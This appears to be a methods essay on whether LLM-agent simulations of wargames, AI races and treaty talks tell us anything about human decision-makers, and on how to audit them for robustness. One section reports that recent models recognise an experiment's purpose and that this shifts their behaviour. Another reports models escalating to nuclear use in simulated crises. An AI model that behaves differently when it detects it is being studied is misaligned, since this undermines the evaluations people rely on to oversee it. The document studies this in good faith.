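The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, which made eight versions of the scenario. For each configuration of a language model, they simulated ten teams in each version, for a total of 80 games. One model played a whole team by writing a discussion between six people and then choosing the team's actions.

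The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. The table shows the number of actions that each model chose about as often as the human teams did, and whether each change to the scenario affected the players' choices.

| Players | Actions matching human frequency | Effect of weapon accuracy | Effect of crew training | Effect of China's posture |
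|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | No | No | Yes |

A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the counts may overstate how closely the models resemble the human players.

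GPT-3.5 matched the most actions, but it was also the only model to respond to crew training, although people did not. For a study of licensing, how players respond to a rule change matters more than how often they take each action. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better on that measure, but two of the three human results were "no effect", and a model can reproduce that result by ignoring the information.

Instructions could also backfire. The president's priorities included avoiding escalation, yet GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing contained those priorities.

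The simulated discussions were poor. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Even so, models chose more aggressively when they wrote out a discussion first than when they chose directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them. All three models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the human teams. A modeller who set the length of the discussion to match human aggressiveness would therefore have made the number of actions less realistic.

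The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and found no significant difference in any model's choices. In the AI race game, however, newer models overreact to a risk-taking persona, which changes their play far more than people's measured attitudes to risk affect how people play. Researchers who vary the temperament of simulated laboratory executives need to check the size of the effect against people, because the model may ignore the description or exaggerate it.

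### Business students and newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on four classroom simulations. Three concerned the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions between the US, China and Taiwan. The fourth concerned a US wildfire, with companies and public agencies as the players. Each group of MBA students represented one country or organisation. In every round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a menu of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two.

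The researchers gave the same background material and menus to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. In the first round, which had 63 decisions, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Gemini and Claude matched the students most often. In the second round, which had 45 decisions, agreement fell to 16% to 33%.

A player choosing at random from menus of three to six options would match the students between one-sixth and one-third of the time, so the second-round scores are about what guessing would produce. The better first-round scores are clearly higher, but it's hard to tell how good they are because the study has only one human choice for each decision. Gemini's 54% would make it about as good a match as a second group of students if two groups would have agreed 55% of the time, but a poor one if they would have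 agreed 90% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but there may be a simpler explanation. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before making their second set of choices. The models had no first-round results to respond to, because the prompt asked each one to decide for every actor in both rounds in a single answer. The wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had no second round, so its absence would have lowered the second-round average anyway.

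The same prompt told the model it was a think tank analyst and had it choose for all sides, whereas each group of students played one side. An analyst who chooses every side's moves can make them fit together in a way that separate players can't. In a licensing simulation with this design, one model would decide how the regulator acts and how every laboratory responds.

Another measure shows that the study provides little evidence on whether models resemble one another more than they resemble people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the human choices included. The researchers conclude that the models were marginally closer to each other than to people. They also once describe the human choices as expert judgement, although the players were students.

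GPT-4o sorted the models' explanations by type of argument and put about a third under "strategic stability and de-escalation", the largest category. The researchers' definition of that category also covered deterrence and the balance of power, so the label may make the models sound more conciliatory than they were.

### Nuclear crises without human players

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash looked much more dangerous in another study published at about the same time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had them and Claude Sonnet 4 play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete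 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that made concessions to the opponent. The most accommodating move they chose was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum.

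GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when games had deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, which is between a threat of strategic strikes (850) and all-out war (1,000). Deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Payne acknowledges this and warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

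Payne's study has no human players. It compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and finds the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high. But those leaders faced real consequences, while the models played a game that rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. People trying to win under those rules might also have used the weapons. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that games generally push human players towards action too. To find out how unusual the models are, researchers would have to have people play the game with the same 30 options and territorial rule.

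### Data about models or data about people

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that treating a game between language models as a wargame is a category error, which is a deeper problem than the lack of a human control group. Wargames, on this account, exist to study human judgement under pressure, including the professional habits, institutional knowledge and group dynamics that players bring. Much of their value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players work out why they acted as they did. A game between language models has none of this, so it provides data about the models rather than about human judgement.

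They don't object to studying models, and they would happily use them to write scenarios, help human players think through an adversary's options, or analyse notes from a game. Some researchers who run such games already limit their claims in this way. For example, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of simulated crises, does not aim to show that models behave like human decision-makers or states.

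League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about models than about how people would fight a war, but they argue that models may still be the right thing to study because future decisions will probably come from people working with AI systems. They would define wargaming as the study of decision-makers, whether human or not. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, also justifies the research partly on the grounds that models are starting to support human strategists. The same argument applies to AI laboratories, whose executives can easily ask a model whether to apply for a licence or move a training run abroad.

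This reply works if the simulation resembles the way the AI system will be used. For an agent that negotiates on a company's behalf, the test has to use the same model version, instructions and tools that the company uses. An AI adviser differs because it makes recommendations that a person can reject. Payne's models played heads of state with full authority, although Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

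How often people follow an AI adviser can matter more than what it recommends. Suppose laboratory executives deciding alone would evade the licence in 50% of cases, and their AI adviser recommends evasion in 80%. If they follow its advice 30% of the time and otherwise decide as they would alone, they will evade the licence in 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59% of cases. A simulation in which the model acts alone would give 80%. To estimate the true figure, researchers need experiments in which people receive the advice and make the decision.

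The reply therefore supports a different claim from the one Panda and Reddie attack. An analyst who says that a simulation predicts how executives will respond to a law still needs evidence about those executives, even if they might consult a chatbot.

### Training data, tuning and the goals of the game

Researchers disagree about why models depart from human behaviour. Panda and Reddie blame the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public material would learn an overly aggressive version of how leaders think. A model could learn a distorted picture of AI laboratories in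 the same way, since its training data can include their press releases and policy statements but not the minutes of their board meetings.

Skewed training data can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without deadlines, even though its training was the same. The data may contain both cautious and aggressive patterns, with the situation determining which one appears.

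Another possible explanation is preference tuning, in which developers train a model further to give answers that people rate highly. Payne suggests that this made GPT-5.2 less inclined to escalate, and that a deadline could override that tendency without removing it entirely. Even the model's most extreme moves included attempts to limit strikes to military targets. Panda and Reddie present the hypothesis as an explanation for escalation, but Payne uses it mainly to explain restraint. Payne couldn't test it without access to OpenAI's training details, but researchers could test it on an openly available model by running the same games before and after tuning.

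In a handful of trial games, League and Dawson found that the instructions may matter more than either kind of training. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war when the agents set their own goals, even after one side received more tactical weapons. Once that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the agents used nuclear weapons. The trials also differed from Payne's games by letting agents describe any move they liked. League and Dawson say that a few runs can't separate these explanations. They propose several hundred games with one fixed model, varying only whether the game sets the goals and whether agents choose from a fixed list of moves.

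A licensing simulation has the same problem. If researchers instruct every laboratory to win the race, frequent evasion may be weak evidence about the model and even weaker evidence about executives, who also have to satisfy investors, employees and courts.

### Too many average players

Language models learn to predict likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes them behave like an "average persona". They recommend comparing models with people on both typical behaviour (the mean) and how widely individuals differ (the variance). In one experiment, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but gave rarer answers much less often than people did.

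A simulation whose agents match the average decision-maker can still get the group's outcome wrong. For example, five laboratories might each abandon a safety pledge once a certain number of the others have done so, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first abandons the pledge immediately, which triggers the second, and so on until all five have left. The average threshold is 2, but in a simulation where all five agents have that threshold, none ever abandons the pledge.

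In the review by Wu and colleagues, all 14 studies with an outside benchmark checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance. Most of those nine found that the models varied less than people. Variety is especially important for some questions, such as when a group reaches a tipping point. Of the nine studies that asked such questions, only four checked both the mean and the variance.

When LLM agents match people's average behavior but vary too little, Wu and colleagues would accept claims about broad patterns if the question doesn't depend on much variety. They would be more cautious about exact proportions and wouldn't interpret the path of any single agent. For example, a licensing study might support the claim that a longer waiting period discourages applications, but not that it discourages 20% of them or that a particular laboratory would give up in the third quarter. If the average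 is also wrong, the simulation may provide very little information about people.

More runs won't add the missing variety. As League and Dawson point out, every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs give a very precise measurement of a biased player. More capable models may not help either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models looked human in aggregate but became more deterministic as they became more capable.

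### Agents that recognise the experiment

People sometimes behave differently when they work out what an experimenter is looking for, and language models may do the same. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examines 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember earlier events, receive minimal steering and be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the results with real human data. Only 14 of the studies met all six.

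To test awareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was about. The models identified the goal in 65.2% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases for strategic games and social dilemmas, the category that most resembles an AI race.

In a pilot review, older models identified a study's goal in only 50.8% of cases, and the paper concludes that the problem grows as models improve. Some of the increase could come from the choice of studies, since the pilot covered 39 papers and the later review covered 350. The models were also asked directly about the purpose, while an agent in the middle of a game might not think about it unless prompted.

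The paper's reruns of earlier experiments provide better evidence that recognition affects behaviour. One tested the theory that people prefer balanced relationships, in which, for example, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked each agent whether its opinion of another would become positive or negative. Agents often named the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups of three ended up balanced. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation and the prompt no longer revealed the experiment's purpose, the figure fell to 34.4%. Many agents then stayed friends with two others who disliked each other.

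When the researchers made the changes separately, hiding the purpose had the largest effect, at 26 percentage points, and making the agents interact had almost none. But *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends hiding the purpose by asking open questions instead of direct ones, and a different question can change an answer even if the model hasn't recognised the experiment. One of the five reruns also kept its original result. A few agents still became far more popular than the rest when they chose friends through conversation instead of seeing how many friends each agent had.

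Steering is easier to fix. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction cut the share of agents who believed the false story from 56% to 33%. The paper allows such instructions when they are part of the research question. A study of ruthless laboratories' responses to licensing, for example, can prompt its agents to be ruthless.

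Nobody has a good way to remove information about experiments from a trained model. The paper suggests using models trained only on historical text, which would contain nothing about studies carried out after, say, 1950. That could work for simulations of rumours or friendship, but the text would also contain nothing about AI laboratories, computing thresholds or the companies the model was supposed to represent.

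## Sensitivity to wording, model choice and simulation design

Comparing agents with people tests only one version of a simulation. The designers could have written the personas as lists instead of paragraphs, used another company's model or let each agent see more of the other agents, and any of these choices might have changed the result. How much such a change weakens the finding depends on the kind of choice that caused it.

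### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Some choices in designing a simulation don't correspond to anything in the real world. Ye and colleagues call these choices context-irrelevant. For example, a real government doesn't act differently because a researcher described it in bullet points, so if a simulated government does, the finding is partly a result of the formatting. The relabelled moves in the AI race game were another example.

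Other choices describe real conditions, and Ye and colleagues call these context-relevant. A treaty among three governments may well last longer than one among ten, so a simulation in which the number made no difference would be hard to believe. If the results change with the number of governments, the claim applies only to certain treaties, but it is not refuted.

The same choice can be relevant to one claim and irrelevant to another. The number of posts a simulated user sees at once is a detail in a study of whether people talk mostly to their own side, but it is the main question in a study of how to design a news feed. A researcher could abuse this flexibility to defend a fragile finding, by deciding afterwards that a choice that changed the result was relevant to the claim. Researchers should classify their choices before they see any results to prevent this.

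### A persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

Ye and colleagues tested a context-irrelevant choice, the format of the agent's persona, by having two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona instructs the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models.

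The same team's follow-up from October 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, also measured how format affects a model's play against four simple programs: one always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one copies its opponent's last move. The table shows the gap in cooperation between the paragraph and list formats, in percentage points.

| Model | Two copies playing each other | One copy playing the simple programs (average) |
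|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 10 |

In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and 23% when it was a list. Two researchers using the same model and game could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether strategic agents sustain cooperation or betray each other. Testing only DeepSeek V3.2 on these two formats would have revealed no problem, although its cooperation fell by 8 points when the persona was a table.

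The three versions differ in wording as well as layout. The paragraph mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence, whereas the list has it as a separate instruction, which could push an agent towards defection. But the table uses almost the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63 points more with the table than with the list. For these two models, layout must account for most of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation was about equally low with the list and the table, so its 36-point drop could come from the wording.

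Testing agents one at a time would have been misleading. For three of the models, the gap in cooperation between the paragraph and the list grew when two copies played each other, possibly because one defection leads to another. GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 59 points between the paragraph and the table when it played the simple programs, but by only 1 point when two copies played each other. A designer who checks each simulated government in isolation may worry about wording that makes little difference in the full simulation and miss wording that affects its outcome.

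Two other changes had smaller effects. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard labels. Ye and colleagues count this framing as context-relevant, so a claim about cooperation should state which framing it applies to. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's largest shift was 14 points, but its play varied too much from run to run for this difference to be statistically significant. A change reported as not significant can therefore be larger than a significant one.

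### A network of agents arguing about AI regulation

The other experiment is closer to a policy simulation. It has 100 agents on a social network. Each has a short biography and a fixed opinion about whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly, rated on a five-point scale. In each of 15 rounds, some agents become active, see recent posts from their neighbours, and choose to post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because opinions are fixed, the experiment can show who interacts with whom but not whether agents become more extreme.

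Ye and colleagues used two measures. One is the share of reposts and replies that stay within the agent's own camp. The other, called assortativity, corrects that share for chance:

(observed share − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance).

If 54% of interactions stay within a camp and chance would give 39%, assortativity is (0.54 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 0.25. Zero means agents ignore camps. The table gives the May results for GPT-5.2, again with 30 runs per condition.

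| What changed | Share within own camp | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Initial clustering of like-minded agents: low, medium, high | 46%, 54%, 54% | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 |
| Best-connected positions held by opponents or supporters of regulation | 69%, 76% | No significant difference |
| Posts shown to each agent: 5 or 10 | 54%, 57% | 0.247, 0.277 |
| Chance of being active in a round: 0.3 or 0.5 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
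| Rounds of memory: 2 or 4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Clustering and the placement of well-connected agents are real features of social networks, so these effects limit the claim. Ye and colleagues interpret the rise from 46% to 54% as a change from mostly mixed discussion to something like an echo chamber. The 50% line is somewhat arbitrary, though, because agents already favoured their own camp in the least clustered network, where assortativity was above zero.

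The October study overturned several of the smaller results from May. Doubling the number of posts raised GPT-5.2's assortativity by only 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.021), and the interval excludes the 0.030 increase found in May. Raising the chance of being active had seemed to have no effect, but in October it significantly increased assortativity in all four models. A longer memory still made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 but strengthened clustering in the other three models. Ye and colleagues don't explain the changes, though they had warned in May that a null result doesn't prove robustness.

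The October study also rewrote the agents' list-style profiles as prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action as before 99.7% of the time but interacted with the same person only 55% of the time. Assortativity was 0.194 lower with prose profiles. In the May results, moving from the least to the most clustered network changed it by only 0.145. The two studies' figures aren't fully comparable, but profile format seems to have mattered at least as much as who could see whose posts.

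### Why the run is the unit of evidence

When agents have the lower chance of being active, 30 runs of the network contain about 13,500 decisions. Ye and colleagues count these as 30 observations because the agents in a run react to one another. If an early argument makes all the agents return to their own side, hundreds of later decisions in that run reflect that one argument.

Suppose six simulated governments sign a treaty limiting the size of AI training runs. In 7 of 10 simulation runs, the treaty collapses within five simulated years, and all six governments leave whenever it does. The estimated probability of collapse is 70%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the treaty might survive more often than it collapses.

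An analyst who counted governments would have 42 departures out of 60, and the same method would give an interval from 57% to 80%. This appears to rule out a treaty that survives half the time, but the extra precision is false. Once one government has left, the other five departures in that run add no information. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that *N* correlated ones are worth:

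*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of observations in each run and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 60 governments in runs of six and a correlation of 1, this is 60 ÷ 6 = 10. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 17. Analysing whole runs avoids having to estimate the correlation.

More runs narrow the interval. If the treaty collapsed in 70 of 100 runs, the interval would be 60% to 78%. Comparing two versions of the simulation takes more runs than many researchers expect. Suppose the treaty collapses in 7 of 10 runs without inspections and 4 of 10 with them. If inspections had no effect and the treaty collapsed about half the time either way, a gap of at least 30 percentage points in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 40%, the researchers would need about 42 runs of each version.

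Repetition only measures what varies between runs. Ye and colleagues' May experiment compared three input networks, one for each level of clustering, so its 30 runs per level provide little evidence about other networks with the same level. The particular network seems to matter. The researchers designed the networks in the test of well-connected agents to have the same medium clustering, yet at least 69% of interactions in them stayed within a camp, compared with 54% in the original medium network. That gap is larger than any effect in the table, and thirty more runs on either network wouldn't explain it. Drawing a new network for each run would include this variation in the confidence interval.

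Repeating a simulation can't reveal an error that every run shares. If the engine makes secret training runs too easy to detect, inspections will look useless in every repetition, and using a second model won't correct the mistake. In a May 2025 blog post, Jessica Hullman compares this with selection bias in studies of people, where a huge sample doesn't necessarily give a better estimate.

### A taxonomy of choices to test

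Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), lists 13 kinds of choice that might affect a result. Eight concern design (what the simulation contains), and five concern representation (how the same content is presented to the model as text). The examples here apply the taxonomy to the invented treaty.

| Kind of choice | Example in the treaty simulation |
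|---|---|
| **Design: the agents** | |
| Model | GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Agent specification | Whether a government's goals include winning the next election |
| Internal state and reasoning | Whether agents update a record of how far they trust each other |
| Memory | The last 4 rounds or the last 8 |
| **Design: their interaction** | |
| Interaction protocol | Governments act at the same time or in turn |
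| Intervention design | Inspections every year or only after an accusation |
| **Design: the whole system** | |
| Environment structure | Which governments can monitor each other's data centres |
| Population and scale | Three, six or ten governments |
| **Representation** | |
| Format | Persona as a paragraph or a list |
| Instruction hierarchy | National goals before or after the treaty's text |
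| Linguistic framing | "Withdrawal" or "breach" |
| Context representation | Past inspections as a table or a story |
| Interaction sequencing | Which government's opening statement comes first |

TRAILS leaves out measurement, which Ye and colleagues treat as a later stage. Measurement could be decisive for the treaty, because the result may be very different if "collapse" means that any government leaves than if it means that most do. An audit that held this definition fixed would not detect that sensitivity.

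### An audit card for an AI treaty

The Social Simulation Audit Card turns the taxonomy into a five-step procedure. The example card below uses an invented claim and invented results. Each version of the simulation has 100 runs with inspections and 100 without.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | In this simulation, inspections make a treaty limiting AI training runs less likely to collapse within five years. The property to preserve is a reduction of more than 10 percentage points in the collapse rate. |
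| 2. Map the changes | Context-irrelevant: persona as a list (representation), longer memory (design), a second model (design). Context-relevant: three or ten governments instead of six (design). |
| 3. Register the audit | Baseline: six governments, paragraph personas, four rounds of memory. Change one thing at a time. The claim survives a change if the whole 95% interval lies above 10 points, and fails if the whole interval lies below 10. Not tested: framing, order of instructions, monitoring between governments. |
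| 4. Report sensitivity | Reduction in points, with 95% interval. Baseline: 30 (17 to 43). List: 28 (15 to 41). Longer memory: 27 (14 to 40). Second model: 32 (19 to 45). Three governments: 33 (20 to 46). Ten governments: −2 (−12 to 8). |
| 5. Scope the claim | Scope-limited: the claim holds for three and six governments but fails for ten. |

The verdict has four possible values. The claim would have been *robust* if it had survived every change in an audit with adequate coverage. If the list had eliminated the effect of inspections, the verdict would have been *implementation-sensitive*, and the researchers would have had no good reason to prefer the paragraph's result. With only 10 runs per version, most of the intervals would have crossed the 10-point line, and the verdict would have been *inconclusive*. The fourth verdict, *scope-limited*, is useful to a negotiator because it gives them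 a reason to find out what goes wrong as more governments join.

The verdict depends heavily on the third step. When Ye and colleagues filled in a card for their own Prisoner's Dilemma, the claim of stable cooperation was clearly implementation-sensitive. In May they used the 50% line to judge the claim that an echo chamber was present, and found it scope-limited. The October study changed this to inconclusive because nobody had specified in advance what would count as an echo chamber. Without a criterion, researchers can measure how much a result changed but can't tell whether the claim still holds.

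A card also can't make up for poorly chosen tests. The list persona passes the invented audit, but DeepSeek V3.2's reaction to the table shows that testing two formats may not be enough.

### Models that change or disappear

An audit applies to the models it tested, which may later become unavailable to other researchers. Of the models in Ye and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 seem safe from retirement for now. OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-5.2 by mid-November 2026, and it normally gives at least six months' notice. But GPT-5-nano, one of the models in the AI race comparison, will shut down on 11 December. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as active. On the same page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice of any retirement and acknowledges that retirements cut off researchers' access to models for comparative studies.

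Gemini 2.5 Flash is already unavailable. On 18 September, Google (2026) limited access to past users but told them the model was not deprecated, then announced its deprecation six weeks later. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements. Such rerouting is more dangerous for research than a shutdown because a rerouted request can return a normal-looking answer from a different model, whereas a request to a retired Claude model fails with an obvious error.

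The model behind a name can also change. The October study used deepseek-v4-flash for its network experiment. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company retrained that model under the same name on 31 July, then retired it on 10 September and redirected its requests to a newer one. The name therefore doesn't identify which of three models produced a result. Zhao and colleagues add that companies may make unannounced changes to the hidden instructions that accompany every request, which could alter agents' behaviour between runs.

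Model providers also withdraw settings. Ye and colleagues fixed temperature and top-p, two settings that control the randomness of a model's output. Google deprecated both in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's interface released in October rejects them. Someone who repeats the experiment on newer models may be unable to use the original settings.

The models used in a study can change or become unavailable within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that 10 of the 15 models it named were no longer available by 17 August, about two months after its measurements ended. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) found that over 18 months, GPT-4's performance on materials-science tasks varied by 9% and GPT-3.5's by 19%, although some of this variation may be random. Nobody seems to have measured this drift in a social simulation, where interaction between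 agents could increase or reduce it.

Missing models are only one reason LLM studies are hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and partly reproduced only two. Most of the obstacles were the same as in other software research, and only deprecated models were specific to language models. Eight studies hadn't named the model they used.

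*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends recording the exact model version, date of access and settings, archiving prompts and sample logs, and including at least one openly available model. Archived replies let others check the analysis after a model has gone, but finding out what the agents would have done under a different treaty requires running the model again. This remains possible with a downloaded model because its files don't change. Zhao and colleagues point out that running one requires suitable hardware and skills. The results also may not carry over to the commercial model in the main study.

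If a finding about governments doesn't hold when a study is rerun with a new model, researchers need the original model to tell whether the new one behaves differently or the first study contained a mistake. Losing the original is harmless only if the finding survives the change, as it ought to. A ministry that expects to rerun a treaty simulation should therefore insist on at least one model that it can store.

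### Are audits unfair or too expensive?

One objection to these audits is that every method is sensitive to something. Rule-based models depend on their starting conditions, and studies of people depend on who takes part and how the researchers analyse the data. Ye and colleagues accept this but reply that other fields have developed ways to handle such sensitivity. Social scientists, for example, can run a multiverse analysis, which repeats a calculation under many reasonable combinations of choices and shows how often the conclusion holds.

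The objection holds against anyone who demands identical numbers from every version, but it doesn't justify skipping the audit. Ye and colleagues don't demand this. They use their card to check only whether a stated claim survives. Language models add a very large set of choices because any prompt can be phrased in countless ways. Hullman notes that researchers often have to adjust an experiment's procedure to get reasonably stable results from a language model. If they stop adjusting when the result looks right and report only the final version, readers can't tell how many other versions gave a different result.

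Cost is a more serious objection. Even with two options for each of the 13 kinds of choice in TRAILS, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, and running each 30 times would take 245,760 runs. At $5 a run, the price in Larooij and Törnberg's example of a simulation with 100 agents, this would cost about $1.2 million. Changing one choice at a time requires only a baseline and 13 alternatives, or 420 runs, which would cost $2,100.

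Most studies need less than that. Ye and colleagues suggest focusing on the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, with a meaningful range of options tested for each, and using several model families before making claims about "LLM agents" in general. They hold exploratory studies to a lower standard than policy advice. Researchers should still list what they didn't test, so that another team can fill the gaps.

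Changing one setting at a time can miss problems that arise only when two choices are combined. Researchers can reduce this risk without adding runs by choosing all 13 settings at random for every run. Each option then appears in about 210 of the 420 runs instead of 30, which gives a more precise estimate of its average effect. Any two settings also appear in all four combinations, with about 105 runs of each, so researchers can check whether, for example, a list persona causes problems only with a particular model.

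## Scenarios and adjudication: what wargaming practice requires

Ye and colleagues don't list the adjudicator separately among the choices they recommend testing, although its rulings can outweigh everything the agents do. Military wargamers have argued about this problem for decades. A scenario sets where a game starts, when it ends and what counts as winning, and the adjudicator decides what each move achieves, so together they can determine the result before any player acts.

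### A race that the adjudicator decides

Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, are racing to build an AI system that can do all of its developer's research. The first to reach a capability score of 200 wins. Alder starts at 110 and Birch at 100, and each round stands for three months. Birch persuades its government to build it new data centres, which open after a year and double the growth rate of its score, while Alder carries on as before.

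The rules don't specify the takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves once AI systems do much of the research), so the adjudicator has to decide it. An adjudicator who expects a slow takeoff lets both scores grow by 10% a round. Alder stays ahead for five rounds, but Birch reaches 200 in round 6, one round before Alder. An adjudicator who expects a fast takeoff uses 25%, and Alder wins in round 3, before the data centres open. The laboratories made identical moves in both games, but an analyst might conclude from the first that public computing power can overturn a lead and from the second that it arrives too late to matter.

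The scenario can have the same effect. If the game stopped after a year, Alder would lead 161 to 146 even in the slow takeoff.

The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in a wargame, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the situation everyone else faces. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study of AI adjudicators, cites this argument.

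### When a wargame produces knowledge

Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, asks in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* when people can trust what they learn from a game. He counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help solve problems. Even a good game can only indicate what might happen and which causes might matter.

What an analyst can learn from a game's outcome depends on how it is decided. In a rigidly assessed game, fixed rules and tables determine every result. If they represent reality well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to the decisions that produced it. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide the results. They have to finish on time and meet the sponsor's objectives, so they sometimes choose the situation they need next and then work out what must have happened to produce it. Such a game can still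 expose a flaw in a plan, but Rubel says it can't show who would win. The race between Alder and Birch has many fixed rules, but the one point that decides the winner is freely assessed.

Defects in the game, which Rubel calls artifacts, can also break the link between decisions and results. If an umpire reads from the wrong table, players base every later decision on the mistake. Players also tend to be bolder than real commanders, because nobody dies and they don't have to prepare for what comes after the last move.

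In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, players had to act quickly on the brink of war to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to make fast, aggressive decisions. The players struck first and won a crushing victory, and the assessment afterwards praised the speed that networked command had made possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. A licensing simulation would have the same flaw if its regulator approved every application overnight.

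Luck can also mislead. In a classroom game, a small fleet crippled a larger one after about five lucky rolls in a row, each with a 20% chance. The probability of five such rolls is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Most wargames are run only once, so a finding can rest on a fluke. LLM-agent simulations have an advantage because researchers can run them hundreds of times and see which results are rare. But a frequent result isn't necessarily informative. Rubel imagines two games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking, but in one the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports.

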